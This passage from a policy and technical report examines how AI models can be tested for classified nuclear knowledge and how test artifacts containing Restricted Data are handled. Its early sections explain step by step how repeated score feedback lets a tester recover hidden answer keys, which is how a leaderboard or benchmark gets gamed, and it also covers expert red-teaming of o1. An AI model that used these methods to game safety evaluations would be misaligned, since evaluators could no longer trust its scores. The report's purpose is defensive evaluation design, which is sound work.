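### What happened on public leaderboards

Machine-learning competitions have faced this problem for years. Kaggle, a website that runs them, scores contestants' predictions against hidden answers and ranks contestants on a public leaderboard as they submit. Because contestants can learn about the hidden answers from these scores, Kaggle computes the final ranking on a separate part of the hidden data.

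*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a contestant can climb a leaderboard without studying the problem. He submits many random lists of yes/no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes the majority vote of the kept lists on each item. Each kept list agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The gain over guessing grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of submissions to items.

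A simulation of the attack used 12,000 hidden answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The score on those 4,000 improved steadily, while the same submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000. In a competition the harm is an inflated score, but in a classified test the harm is that the contestant's list has moved closer to the answer key.

Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used scores to recover hidden answers in a real competition on cervical cancer screening. The contest used log-loss, a score that depends on how confident the contestant was in each answer. By choosing the confidences carefully, he worked out the answers a few at a time, reached a perfect score in the first stage and ranked fourth of 848 without training a classifier. He also showed in simulation that a similar attack works with plain accuracy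 on an unknown but fixed subset of the items, so an evaluator gains little by secretly scoring only some of them.

Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* that a single log-loss score can be enough to recover every answer if the organiser reports it with unlimited precision. Some of their attacks also work despite added noise and limited precision. The idea is much the same as with the point values of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

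Evidence from ARC Prize, a competition on abstract puzzles, is less dramatic but closer to how people test AI models. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that four competitions used the same 100 hidden tasks and gave participants about 10,000 scores on them. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), participants could infer features of the hidden tasks from how scores changed when they modified their submissions. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) fairly calls this kind of score reporting "a slow information leak". Neither ARC Prize report shows that anyone recovered a particular answer.

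A classified test with open-ended items should leak more slowly, because each item has many possible answers and random guesses rarely hit the right one. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) found, in theory and experiment, that having more possible answers limits how much a contestant can gain from repeated scores. This protection is weaker against a capable model, which may already have narrowed a thousand values to two.

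The other reason is that the answers come from a model rather than a contestant who can type anything. But a developer can train or instruct its model to give particular answers, so this helps only if the evaluators choose the settings and watch for odd behaviour.

### Defences and their costs

Capping the number of submissions is the simplest defence and probably the best. Five total scores on 87 items can reveal at most about 32 bits, compared with up to 87 bits from a separate grade for each item. A cap makes the measured score less reliable because a model's answers vary between runs. If a model gets about half the items right, the standard error of its score on 87 items is 5.4 percentage points. A cap also prevents the developer from checking every safety fix.

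A cap fails if one contestant can enter under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) analysed a defence by Blum and Hardt and found that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. In an AI test, the accounts might be several versions of one model, or several companies that share their results.

A strict cap on graded attempts also makes it harder to test many versions of a model and publish only the most favourable score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies could do this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. In simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, and this didn't require recovering any answers. On a test of dangerous knowledge, companies would instead be tempted to publish the lowest score.

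**Coarse bands.** An evaluator might report only whether a model scored 0–21, 22–43, 44–65 or 66–87. Scores of 44 and 65 then look the same, while 43 and 44 look different, so the bands describe both pairs poorly. Bands can also reveal whether individual answers are correct. A tester can replace answers with deliberately wrong ones, one at a time, until the band changes. The score is then close enough to the boundary that the tester can change single answers and use the band to check them.

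Rounding alone protects less than it appears to. Blum and Hardt's voting attack works even when every reported score is off by up to one over the square root of the number of items. For 87 items, that is about nine items in either direction, although the proof concerns large tests and the exact figure may not hold for a small one. Blum and Hardt also point out that a finely rounded score carries only a constant factor more bits than a coarse one, so how often the organiser releases a new score matters more than how finely it is rounded.

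The evaluator can add a random number to each total. Noise with a standard deviation of five items would hide the effect of changing one answer. It would also raise the standard error from 5.4 to about 7.9 percentage points, which is tolerable for a rough warning but bad for comparing two similar models. If the tester can resubmit the same answers and get fresh noise each time, averaging 400 totals reduces the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter of an item. The evaluator therefore also needs to cap submissions.

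**Reporting only improvements.** Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of a tenth of the scale, a contestant can see at most about 11 different scores, however often he submits. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle photo contest through a version that sets the margin automatically, and the rankings were very close to Kaggle's.

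In a safety test, a developer that adds safeguards wants to see the score for dangerous knowledge fall, but the Ladder would keep showing the old, higher score. The Ladder's guarantee is also useful only for large tests, because the worst-case error is proportional to the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of items. With ten submissions and 87 items, that expression is about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, before multiplying by any constants.

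Using fresh items for the final score prevents the running scores from revealing anything about those items. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes how the contest now does this, with 120 semi-private tasks for scores during the competition and another 120 for the final scoring. For a classified test, cleared specialists, who are scarce, would have to write twice as many items. Splitting the existing 87 items instead would raise the standard error on each half to about 7.5 percentage points. A second set also doesn't protect the answers in the first, which are just as secret.

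### Markings, silence and changed safeguards

All these defences deal with scores, but an evaluator can give away grades without reporting any. The least obvious way is through classification review, which can reveal grades even when the reviewer grades nothing and follows the rules exactly. Suppose the tester sends 200 outputs about bell metal for review, and the derivative classifier returns 170 as unclassified and keeps 30. If a wholly wrong answer is probably not Restricted Data, the 30 probably each contain something right. The tester can identify them because she still has copies of all 200.

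Marking all 200 as classified would hide the difference, but a classifier is not free to do that, because the eCFR text of Part 1045 provides for sanctions against negligent or deliberate misclassification. It also recognises classification by association or compilation, where items reveal more together than singly, and this may justify protecting the whole batch. A safer course is to decide before the test that every output for a given item will stay on the classified system, right or wrong. Uncleared developers would then lose the harmless outputs along with the dangerous ones.

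Silence can also reveal the secret, as in the briefing's example of an official who, asked about weapons in three countries, answers "No", "No" and "No comment". The bulletin recommends refusing to comment on whole subjects, with a reply such as "We do not comment on this type of information". For a test, this means deciding before seeing any outputs which topics to grade openly, and withholding every grade on the others.

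Delay can be just as informative. If reviews normally take two days and one takes three weeks, the tester learns that something in that output needed attention. The briefing treats it as improper to say that the review of a book is slow partly because the book contains so much classified information. Returning all results on a fixed date removes the signal, but testers must then wait for the slowest review. In conversation, even a pause can give the answer away. This is one argument for the written-only rule in the Nth Country Experiment, a 1960s exercise in which young physicists tried to design a bomb without access to secrets.

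A developer can reveal a grade by acting on it. Suppose that after a classified test on bells, a model starts refusing questions about tin but still answers questions about the clapper. Anyone who saved its earlier outputs on tin has a reason to trust them, though a weak one, since developers block many topics out of general caution. The developer can make the change less revealing by restricting the whole subject of bells, which would also block harmless questions, or by including the change in a scheduled update. It should not leave a dangerous answer available merely to avoid confirming it.

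### When a coarse verdict is safe enough

One reply is that evaluators rarely need to publish grades for individual answers. They can publish an overall result, such as that a model answered more than half of the items correctly, and an adversary could do very little with that.

An overall score often reveals little about which answers are correct. Suppose a model has an independent, even chance of being right on each of 87 items, and the evaluator announces only that it got at least 44 right. An adversary who holds all the outputs goes from being 50 per cent sure of each to about 54 per cent sure, so he still doesn't know which ones to believe.

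The result is quite different if the outputs tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose the adversary thinks the model is either an expert that gets 95 per cent of such questions right or a bluffer that gets 5 per cent right, and considers the two equally likely. He is again 50 per cent sure of each output. The same announcement still carries only about one bit, but it now leaves him about 95 per cent sure of every output. Real models are somewhere between these two cases, and a model good at one question about bell metal is usually good at the next. A verdict is therefore not safe just because it carries few bits.

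A coarse verdict is safest when the threshold is far enough below a perfect score that a passing model could have given many wrong answers. The items should cover many separate facts, so that a pass doesn't confirm any particular recipe. The evaluator should fix the threshold in advance and announce the verdict once, without subtotals that anyone could subtract from it. Keeping the items and outputs private also helps, although an adversary who can use the model may ask it their own questions.

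A negative verdict usually reveals less than a positive one. Reporting that a model failed most of the items makes its answers less credible, and an adversary gains little from knowing which source to ignore. A positive verdict is more useful both to the public and to an adversary, who learns which model to consult even if he learns nothing about any single answer. A cleared official therefore has to review the wording of the verdict itself before anyone releases it.

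## Grading with unclassified questions and uncleared experts

A grader who has never seen the classified answer cannot confirm it. The no-comment rule therefore doesn't prevent an AI developer with no cleared staff from testing a model's nuclear knowledge with public sources and uncleared experts. However, the grades don't measure whether the model's answers are right.

Such a developer has four substitutes for a true answer key. It can take answers from published literature, see whether several experts agree, check the model's answers against one another, or rate how specific and useful an answer looks.

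### Answers from published literature

If the answer key comes from textbooks and journals, a grade measures whether the model can reproduce or work out what experts have published. For civil subjects, matching the literature is nearly the same as being right, because many engineers have used it and corrected it. The literature on a secret subject may be incomplete, be out of date or repeat somebody's guess.

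Suppose the handbooks say that bell metal contains 20 per cent tin, but the government foundry secretly uses 22. An answer key based on the handbooks gives the point for 20 and penalises a model that has worked out 22, which is the kind of model the test is supposed to catch. The key is correct except where the secret differs from the published figure. In a multiple-choice question, 22 may not even be an option.

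Two US national laboratories have built tests of civil nuclear knowledge in this way. *Nuclear QA* (Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023) describes 100 questions that experts wrote at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, with funding from the NNSA's nonproliferation research office. A typical easy question is how many neutrons a uranium-238 atom contains. Three quarters of the questions need only short answers, and the rest are open-ended.

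Automatic grading failed even on these unclassified questions. A program that compares letters gives "H" half marks as the symbol for helium (He), and one that compares numbers accepts 7.99 as the atomic number of oxygen, which has to be a whole number. So an expert read every answer and graded it from 5 (correct) to 1 (nonsense), with 3 for an answer that was wrong but related to the question.

All four models did badly, though they were small even for 2023. Llama 2 got 27 answers fully right, Galactica 16, Flan-T5 13 and UnifiedQA 5. But Flan-T5 had the best average grade, 3.09 against 2.90 for Llama 2, because half of its answers were wrong but related. Acharya and colleagues therefore ranked the models by the number of correct answers. Without an answer key, they could not have counted correct answers, and Flan-T5 would have looked slightly better than Llama 2 despite getting about half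 as many right.

*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026), the larger successor from Los Alamos National Laboratory, contains 1,239 questions based on a published nuclear engineering textbook. Of these, 750 are true/false or yes/no, 206 require a number and 283 require a short phrase, such as "isotopes". Experts wrote some of the true/false questions, and the numerical ones came from the textbook's exercises. A language model, Llama 3 70B, drafted the rest, and people then removed the defective and ambiguous ones. The table gives the percentage correct, averaged over three runs.

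| Model | True/false | Numerical | Short phrase | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.9 | 72.3 | 81.0 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2 | 66.5 | 82.3 | 78.4 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 79.2 | 74.1 | 79.3 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 73.1 | 67.0 | 74.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.0 | 57.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.7 | 47.1 | 48.7 | 62.4 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 57.0 | 58.4 | 70.8 | 60.4 |
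| Mistral 7B | 38.3 | 3.1 | 51.6 | 35.5 |

Some of these figures probably reflect the test as much as the models. Mistral 7B scores below chance on the true/false questions, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the required format. The four best models all score within about a point of 80 per cent on the same questions. Those questions may be hard, or the answer key may contain mistakes that lower every good model's score.

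A numerical answer passes if it is within 15 per cent of the key, so 174 counts as correct when the key is 200. An autograder marks short-phrase answers by comparing them with the reference answers. It cannot independently detect errors in the references, and Yuchi and colleagues list a comparison with expert graders as future work.

A good score on these two tests shows competence in nuclear engineering, which both weapons programmes and power stations need. Neither test is designed to measure weapons knowledge.

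### OpenAI's test of o1

The system card for OpenAI's o1 model, a published report on the model's tests and safeguards, contains the fullest early account of a developer testing for weapons knowledge on its own (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI used two sets of multiple-choice questions and a series of expert conversations. Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer and security fellow at MIT, wrote both sets of questions.

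The first set has 222 questions on nuclear engineering and emphasises topics that matter for nonproliferation. The released version of o1 beat GPT-4o, an older model, by 20 per cent. The second set has 87 harder questions that require expert knowledge, practical know-how and calculation, and o1 scored 70 per cent. The card groups them into "nine topics" but lists ten. Only two concern making nuclear material or a nuclear explosive, and the others are about radioactive sources, dispersal, sabotage and detection. Much of the second set is therefore not closely related to the secrets that the Atomic Energy Act mainly protects.

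A score of 70 per cent on 87 questions has a standard error of about five points. If each question had four options, a model that knew 60 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 70 per cent on average. It is also hard to judge whether 70 per cent is a high score, because OpenAI describes no comparison with experts for the nuclear sets. For a comparable biology set in the same card, it reports scores of 57 per cent for the median expert and 80 per cent for the experts' consensus.

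For the conversations, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team recruited nine experts in radiological and nuclear subjects. The experts learned the company's four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) and took a 20-question quiz to show they understood them. They then tried to get help with a weapon from a version of o1 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse, and rated each conversation.

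The final ratings were Low for 32 of the 42 conversations and Medium for 10. Four were first rated High, but other experts reviewed those and lowered them to Low or Medium. The released version of o1 refused all the Medium and High prompts, and OpenAI rated the model Low overall for this risk.

OpenAI used no classified information or Restricted Data for this rating, and it acknowledged that it therefore could not judge some steps in making a weapon. It wrote that a full assessment would require working with the Department of Energy.

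### What the experts were rating

An expert without access to the true answer can still judge whether an output is specific, complete and consistent with what he or she already knows. These are reasonable signs of useful help, and graders can score them with a rubric, but a fluent wrong answer also shows them. For example, a bell recipe that gives the percentage of tin to one decimal place, a pouring temperature and a cooling time looks more useful than one that gives only "about a fifth tin", even if the detailed recipe produces a bell that cracks.

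In OpenAI's biology tests, 46 experts compared the models' answers with verified answers from human experts. They preferred o1's answer 75 per cent of the time for accuracy, 69 per cent for clarity and 80 per cent for ease of execution. For the classified steps of nuclear weapons work, an uncleared panel has no verified answer to compare with the model's. It could still rate clarity and ease of execution, but could only offer an opinion on accuracy.

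It is reasonable to use ratings of apparent usefulness when deciding what a model should refuse, because honest users lose very little when it withholds a detailed but wrong recipe. Graders can also recognize a refusal without an answer key. The finding that o1 refused the Medium and High prompts is therefore perhaps the most solid result in the exercise, although it covers only the prompts that those nine people thought of.

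The second review of the High ratings could correct false alarms but not missed dangers, because only conversations initially rated High or above went to more experts. If an expert failed to recognise a correct answer, they would have rated the conversation Low, and no one else would have reviewed it. To find such mistakes, OpenAI would have had to send some of the Low-rated conversations for review too, preferably to people who knew more than the first group.

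Experts who once worked on weapons are the hardest to use as graders. They may recognise a right answer immediately, but section 227 of the Act still binds them, and giving a High rating with a reason could confirm a secret. Experts without that background are freer to grade but have less knowledge to judge the answers by. OpenAI screened its experts for industry and government experience but did not say whether any of them had held a clearance.

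### How plausible wrong answers distort a score

Uncleared experts reject some correct answers because the answers are unfamiliar, and accept some wrong ones because they are plausible. Accepting wrong answers is the more serious mistake when most of the outputs are wrong.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs, of which 20 per cent are right. The graders pass 90 per cent of the right outputs. They also pass 60 per cent of the wrong ones, because these look plausible.

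| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 180 | 480 | 660 |
| Failed | 20 | 320 | 340 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The graders pass 66 per cent of the outputs, more than three times the share that is correct. Of the 660 outputs they pass, only 180, or 27 per cent, are correct.

There is a standard correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If none of the outputs were right, 60 per cent would pass. If all of them were right, 90 per cent would. The observed 66 per cent lies a fifth of the way from 60 to 90, so a fifth of the outputs are right. As a formula,

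share right = (pass rate − pass rate for wrong outputs) / (pass rate for right outputs − pass rate for wrong outputs) = (0.66 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.20.

The correction recovers the true total but doesn't identify which outputs are right. It also depends on the two error rates, the 90 and the 60. To measure them, someone with the true key has to sort a sample of outputs into right and wrong before looking at the grades.

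Guessing the graders' error rates does not work, because small changes in them greatly change the estimated share of correct outputs. The same 66 per cent pass rate means that 40 per cent of the outputs are right if the graders pass 50 per cent of wrong outputs, but only 4 per cent if they pass 65 per cent. With no information about the error rates, a 66 per cent pass rate is compatible with any true score from 0 to 100.

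An uncleared tester might try to measure the rates on a neighbouring subject where the answers are public, such as reactor physics. The experts will probably do better there, since they can check what they read. Suppose they pass 95 per cent of right answers and only 20 per cent of wrong ones. Putting those rates into the formula gives an estimate that 61 per cent of the answers on the original subject are right, when the true share is 20 per cent. Using rates from an easier subject can make the estimate nearly as wrong as it would be with no correction.

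A small test also makes the corrected score imprecise. Even when the tester knows both error rates exactly, the correction divides by the difference between them (0.30 in the example), which magnifies the sampling error. With 87 independent outputs, the tester would report a corrected score of 20 per cent with a standard error of about 17 percentage points.

### Whether more experts help

In the example, using several uncleared experts instead of one does not raise the share of passed outputs that are right. Suppose three experts with the same error rates judge each output independently and the majority decides. They pass 97 per cent of the right outputs, which is more than one expert would, but also 65 per cent of the wrong ones, so the share of passed outputs that are right is still 27 per cent. Majority voting reduces errors only when each voter is right more often than not, and each of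 these experts passes more than half of the wrong outputs.

A stricter rule would require all three to pass an output. They would then pass 73 per cent of right outputs and 22 per cent of wrong ones, and 46 per cent of the outputs that pass would be right. But more than a quarter of the right outputs would fail, which makes the rule a poor choice for a test meant to detect danger.

Even that gain assumes that the experts make their mistakes independently. Nuclear engineers have mostly read the same textbooks, so where the open literature is wrong, they are likely to make the same mistake. If all three believe the handbook's figure of 20 per cent tin, they will agree, but their agreement adds no evidence that the figure is right. Agreement among uncleared experts is good evidence of correctness only if they have separate ways of finding out the answer.

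### Checking a model against itself

The fourth method needs no experts. The tester checks whether a model's answers are consistent by asking the same question many times, asking it in several wordings, or asking for quantities that must fit together. If a model says that a bell is 78 per cent copper and 24 per cent tin, the tester can reject the answer without knowing the foundry's recipe, because the figures add up to 102 per cent. The oxygen answer of 7.99 can be rejected in the same way.

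Repetition also sets a ceiling on the score. Suppose a model answers the tin question 20 times and gives 20 per cent in 12 runs and 22 per cent in the other eight. Only one value can be right, so the model cannot be right in more than 60 per cent of its runs. Averaged over all the items, the share of the most common answer is an upper limit on the model's accuracy, and the tester can calculate it without any key. (The tester must first decide which differently worded answers mean the same thing, and for open-ended outputs that is difficult.)

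Consistency checks cannot set a lower limit on a model's score. A model that has learned the handbook will answer 20 every time, giving it a ceiling of 100 per cent and a true score of zero. The checks can therefore show that a weak model is unreliable, but they usually don't help the tester judge a strong one, because a consistent answer may be either correct and classified or a mistake the model repeats.

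### What developers published after o1

OpenAI kept using both question sets for a while. Its 2025 system card for deep research, a system that browses the web to write reports, gives a score of 74 per cent on the 87 questions, three or four more correct answers than o1. On the 222 questions, deep research was 3 per cent ahead of o1, and every model tested except GPT-4o scored about the same. The nuclear section of the card describes no conversations with experts and repeats the caveat about Restricted Data.

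OpenAI then stopped tracking nuclear threats under the framework it uses to decide which risks to monitor. An early version had tracked them in one category with chemical, biological and radiological threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It moves nuclear and radiological capabilities to "Research Categories", areas that need more work or do not yet meet the criteria for tracking.

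One of those criteria is that the company can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. OpenAI does not specify which criterion nuclear capability failed, but it says any response would involve US government bodies and have to account for "the complexity of classified information handling". If nuclear capability failed the testing criterion, OpenAI stopped tracking it partly because the company lacked the clearance to measure the risk, and its removal from the list does not mean the risk is small.

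OpenAI wrote in its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". The company promises to keep working on threat models and to consult national security officials, but it describes its two higher risk tiers in this area only in terms of chemical and biological threats.

The system cards have followed the frameworks. OpenAI rates its models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement in the introduction to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the capability tests go directly from biology to cybersecurity. This is equally consistent with OpenAI having dropped the two question sets and with it running them without publishing the scores.

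Anthropic has handed nuclear testing of its models to the government. According to WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, a company official said that the NNSA tests successive Claude models on its own secure cloud. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 has a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations, but the threat models and listed tests in it concern biology. Anthropic used the same heading in its card for Claude Opus 4.6, and the heading does not by itself show that anybody ran a nuclear test.

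Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines one of its risk domains as help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, and the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists "nuclear information risks" within its scope. The company's *Frontier Safety* page lists version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, as the latest, and that version still has a section on all four kinds of threat. Google has therefore kept nuclear risk within its formal scope, whereas OpenAI has taken it off the tracked list. This difference in policy is not evidence about what either company tests. The examples of these three companies also don't show what others, such as Meta and xAI, do.

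### The case for testing in the open

A developer can run an open test of 87 multiple-choice questions on every new version of a model and have a program score the answers the same day. OpenAI argues in its framework that more frequent releases require tests that scale like this, with slower, deeper assessments to check them occasionally. Using experts takes more resources, but a project with nine experts and 42 conversations is still small compared with a classified test.

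They are also repeatable. Anybody can rerun a published test, but models learn from published material and can look it up. When OpenAI tested deep research on college-level hacking puzzles, excluding the runs in which the model had found hints or solutions online cut its success rate from 57 to 39 per cent. OpenAI avoided this problem with the nuclear sets by never publishing them, so only the company can repeat those tests.

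The best argument for unclassified questions is that they give early warning. A model that cannot do textbook reactor physics is unlikely to be much help with a weapon, except by repeating leaked information. A low score is therefore reassuring, and a sharp rise, like the one from GPT-4o to o1, is a reason to ask the government for a better test. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score on them does not prove that a model has it.

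That argument has weakened as models have improved. Current models do not fail these tests, so another high score gives no further warning. The best four models in the Los Alamos study score within a point of one another, and by 2025 OpenAI's 222 questions had stopped separating its newer models. Harder questions would help for a time, but an uncleared author who keeps making them harder and more relevant to weapons will eventually be unable to write the answer key.

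The main argument against open testing is that people may read too much into its results. OpenAI concluded that neither o1 nor deep research could "meaningfully assist" in developing nuclear weapons, but said both times that it had only unclassified information to judge from. The deep research system card also noted that fissile material is tightly controlled, expensive and hard to conceal. That is a good reason to think the overall risk is low, but it would be equally good if the model had scored 100 per cent on the nuclear questions. OpenAI did not say what score would have changed its conclusion.

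Even so, the company would have done better to keep publishing the scores. They took few resources to produce, showed outsiders a trend and came with a clear caveat. Developers can reasonably use open tests to check refusals, watch for sudden changes and decide when to call in cleared testers.

Open testing has a legal risk that grows with the model's ability. If o1 had given a correct and specific weapons detail in one of the conversations, OpenAI would probably have had Restricted Data in its chat logs. An uncleared expert might have taken the detail for an ordinary mistake, rated the conversation Low and left the log where it was.

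## Handling prompts, transcripts and answer keys that may contain Restricted Data

If a model writes a correct weapons detail, the log may be classified immediately, and the company may have a dozen copies of it by the next morning. An uncleared tester cannot tell afterwards which records are harmless and which are dangerous. Testers therefore need to decide how to store and label every test artifact before they send the first prompt.

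### What each artifact can disclose

A test question can disclose a fact before any model answers it. In the imaginary country where bell-casting is secret, the question "The foundry pours its metal at 1,100 degrees; how long should the bell cool?" discloses the pouring temperature if the figure is correct. Even a question that states no facts shows what its author thought worth asking. That reveals little if the author worked from textbooks, but more if the author has a clearance.

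Testers can easily overlook that a multiple-choice question can still reveal most of the secret after they remove the answer key. Suppose a cleared bell-founder asks for the percentage of tin in a secret alloy and offers 20.4, 21.7, 22.0 and 23.5. If the secret was one of a thousand equally likely values, the options narrow it to four, which reveals log2(1,000/4), or about 8 of the 10 bits needed to identify it. Options from an uncleared author reveal much less, because nothing guarantees that any of them is right.

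An answer key written by a cleared author is a short list of classified facts. An uncleared author's key comes from published sources, but these can contain information that is still classified, and under the eCFR text of Part 1045, a new document that incorporates such information needs its own review. Page references are also a risk. The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014), the GEN-16 bulletin, allows cleared employees to cite a well-known public source that contains some classified information only if the citation does not point to the classified part. A key that gives the exact page for each answer would point to it.

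Outputs often contain more than the tester asked for. Many models also write a reasoning trace before the final answer. A model may state the foundry's percentage in its trace and then refuse to give it in its output, so a tester who checks only the outputs would record the run as harmless. If the model can search the web, its queries may reveal the same detail to an outside company.

Logs and backups create additional copies, and every copy needs the same protection as the original. One output may be stored in the developer's server log, the tester's database, a nightly backup, an error-monitoring service and a slide presentation.

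The input to an autograder probably concentrates sensitive information more than any other artifact, because it combines the question, the model's answer and the correct answer. The autograder's explanation of its grade is another output that may contain Restricted Data. Even a file of grades identifies the correct outputs to anyone who has those outputs. Reports tend to quote the most striking outputs as examples, and those are the most likely to be sensitive.

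### Association and compilation

A reviewer may have to classify a test even after finding every item in it unclassified. The eCFR text gives two ways this happens.

The first is association, in which two or more unclassified facts, combined in a specific way, make a classified statement. One item in the bell test might include a dealer's catalogue entry showing that alloy B contains 22 per cent tin, and another might include a shipping record showing that the government foundry buys only alloy B. Both facts are public, but together they give the recipe. Two Confidential facts can also combine to make a Secret one.

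Checking items one at a time will not find these combinations. A test of 87 items contains 3,741 pairs. If the model answers each item 20 times, the 1,740 outputs form about 1.5 million pairs. Nobody will read them all, so the derivative classifier needs to see the whole set at once and know the subject well enough to spot the few pairs that matter.

Unclassified pieces of information can become classified as a compilation if their "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value. A good test author works hard on all three, selecting questions that separate people who can do the job from people who can't, arranging them by stage or difficulty, and trying to leave out no important stage. A would-be bell-founder might use 87 questions by an expert as a syllabus, but would learn very little about where the difficulties lie from 5,000 random questions about metal.

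The added value must be enough to merit classification, and a set of textbook questions on reactor physics probably adds far too little. The risk is higher when the author has a clearance, because her choice of questions then reflects what she knows to be important.

A derivative classifier may classify by association, but may classify by compilation only if a guide covers that kind of collection. Without such a guide, only the Director of the Office of Classification can classify Restricted Data by compilation. A classifier who marks individual passages in a document classified by association gives each associated passage the level of the combined statement. Part 1045 forbids marking individual passages in a compilation, so a tester can't use the markings to remove a few problem items and circulate the rest.

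A tester can lower the risk by storing items, outputs and grades separately, giving few people access to more than one of them, and leaving out notes on why each item matters. Part 1045 recommends moving classified passages into a separate addendum where this simplifies handling. An addendum works better for association than for compilation, because a revealing set of 87 questions may still be revealing after ten are removed.

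### From suspicion to a ruling

Sections 1045.125 to 1045.140 set out what should happen to an artifact that may contain Restricted Data.

| Stage | Who acts | When |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the artifact and mark it as a working paper | Whoever generates or holds it | Before any review |
| Review it | A derivative classifier | Before it leaves the group that produced it or goes into permanent files, and in any case if anyone keeps it more than 180 days |
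| Refer it, if no guide or marked source applies | The classifier, through the agency's Restricted Data management official, to the Director | No limit for forwarding it |
| Check it against existing guidance | The Director | Within 30 days |
| Report a new ruling, if existing guidance does not settle it | The Director | Within 90 days of receiving it |
| Review it for public release | The Director or another authorised Department of Energy official | Before release |

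A prompt, transcript or answer key that may contain Restricted Data must first be protected at the highest level and category it might contain. A working paper carries the date it was created or last changed, the words "Draft" or "Working Paper" on its cover, and the potential level and category at the top and bottom of every page. It does not need the formal Restricted Data warning, and people can mark it without a classifier's authority. On drives and other media without pages, the marking has to be visible both to someone holding the object and to someone reading the files.

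The tester has to guess the classification level. Secret Restricted Data is a sensible minimum, since Part 1045 requires at least that much protection while a referral is pending. The Department of Energy raised the minimum from Confidential in 2018 because most Restricted Data is Secret.

The 180 days run from the date the document was created or last changed. An answer key that its author keeps revising can therefore remain a working paper for a long time. A transcript does not change, so one from 1 March needs a review if the tester still has it after 28 August. If a backup system keeps everything indefinitely, the first nightly backup arguably counts as filing the transcript permanently, which would require a review much sooner. Sending a document to a classifier for review does not count as releasing it outside the group, because Part 1045 treats that coordination as part of producing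 the document.

Holders of an artifact used to have to get it reviewed if they believed it might contain Restricted Data. In 2018 the Department of Energy began requiring review of anything that "potentially contains" it, explaining that the holder's belief may be unreliable. This change is reasonable for weapons laboratories, where the holders know the subject. It's harder to apply to AI outputs, because almost any confident paragraph on a relevant topic potentially contains Restricted Data.

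### How far these duties reach a private company

On its face, Part 1045 binds a company with no clearance or government contract as much as it binds a weapons laboratory.

The department described its rule more narrowly in 2018. In assessing the cost to small businesses, it wrote that the rule applies to federal agencies and to private entities "who have access to RD". This economic estimate can't override the text of the regulation, but it suggests that the department wasn't thinking of companies whose software might produce Restricted Data by accident.

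Such a company also cannot carry out several of the duties alone. It has no government-approved storage for Secret Restricted Data. It has no derivative classifier, since most classifiers need a written designation under an agency's procedures, and no Restricted Data management official to forward a difficult case, since only agencies appoint them. A contract with an agency removes much of this difficulty, because agencies must write the requirements of Part 1045 into contracts that involve Restricted Data, and a contractor's employee can be a derivative classifier.

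Part 1045 also does little to deter outsiders. Negligent or deliberate breaches that cause misclassification can lead to civil or criminal penalties, but for other breaches it lists only administrative sanctions, such as reprimand, suspension and termination, which the government can hardly impose on employees of an outside company. The department's procedures for civil penalties over classified information are in Part 824. According to Foley & Lardner, the sunset proposal still pending in July 2026 would make Part 824 expire after a year unless the department extended it. The Act's criminal sections apply regardless of Part 1045 or Part 824.

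The duty that most clearly applies to a private company is review before public release, which covers anyone who "generates or possesses" the matter. The sensible course is to comply with that duty, carry out the parts of the other duties that need no clearance (dating, labelling and restricting access), and ask the Department of Energy how to handle the rest. Cleared employees have less basis to dispute their duties, since they are explicitly required to submit material for review.

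### Official guidance on spills

A spill happens when classified information reaches a system not approved for it. The main public procedure is the Committee on National Security Systems' *National Instruction on Classified Information Spillage* (2008). It requires immediate notice to the information's owner, the local security managers and an incident response centre, followed by a quick inquiry into whether a spill has happened. If it has, staff contain it while preserving evidence, and a team investigates when it happened, who had access, which systems the information passed through and where it is now. The team must also consider whether further inquiry would increase the damage.

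The instruction covers private systems. If a system's owner has no government contract, agencies must still ensure that an inquiry takes place, and they follow the other steps "to the extent practical". But the committee wrote the instruction for National Security Information, so it applies to Restricted Data partly by analogy. It also depends on the information having an owner who can recognise it. When a model has written the information, the first task is to find out whether a spill has occurred.

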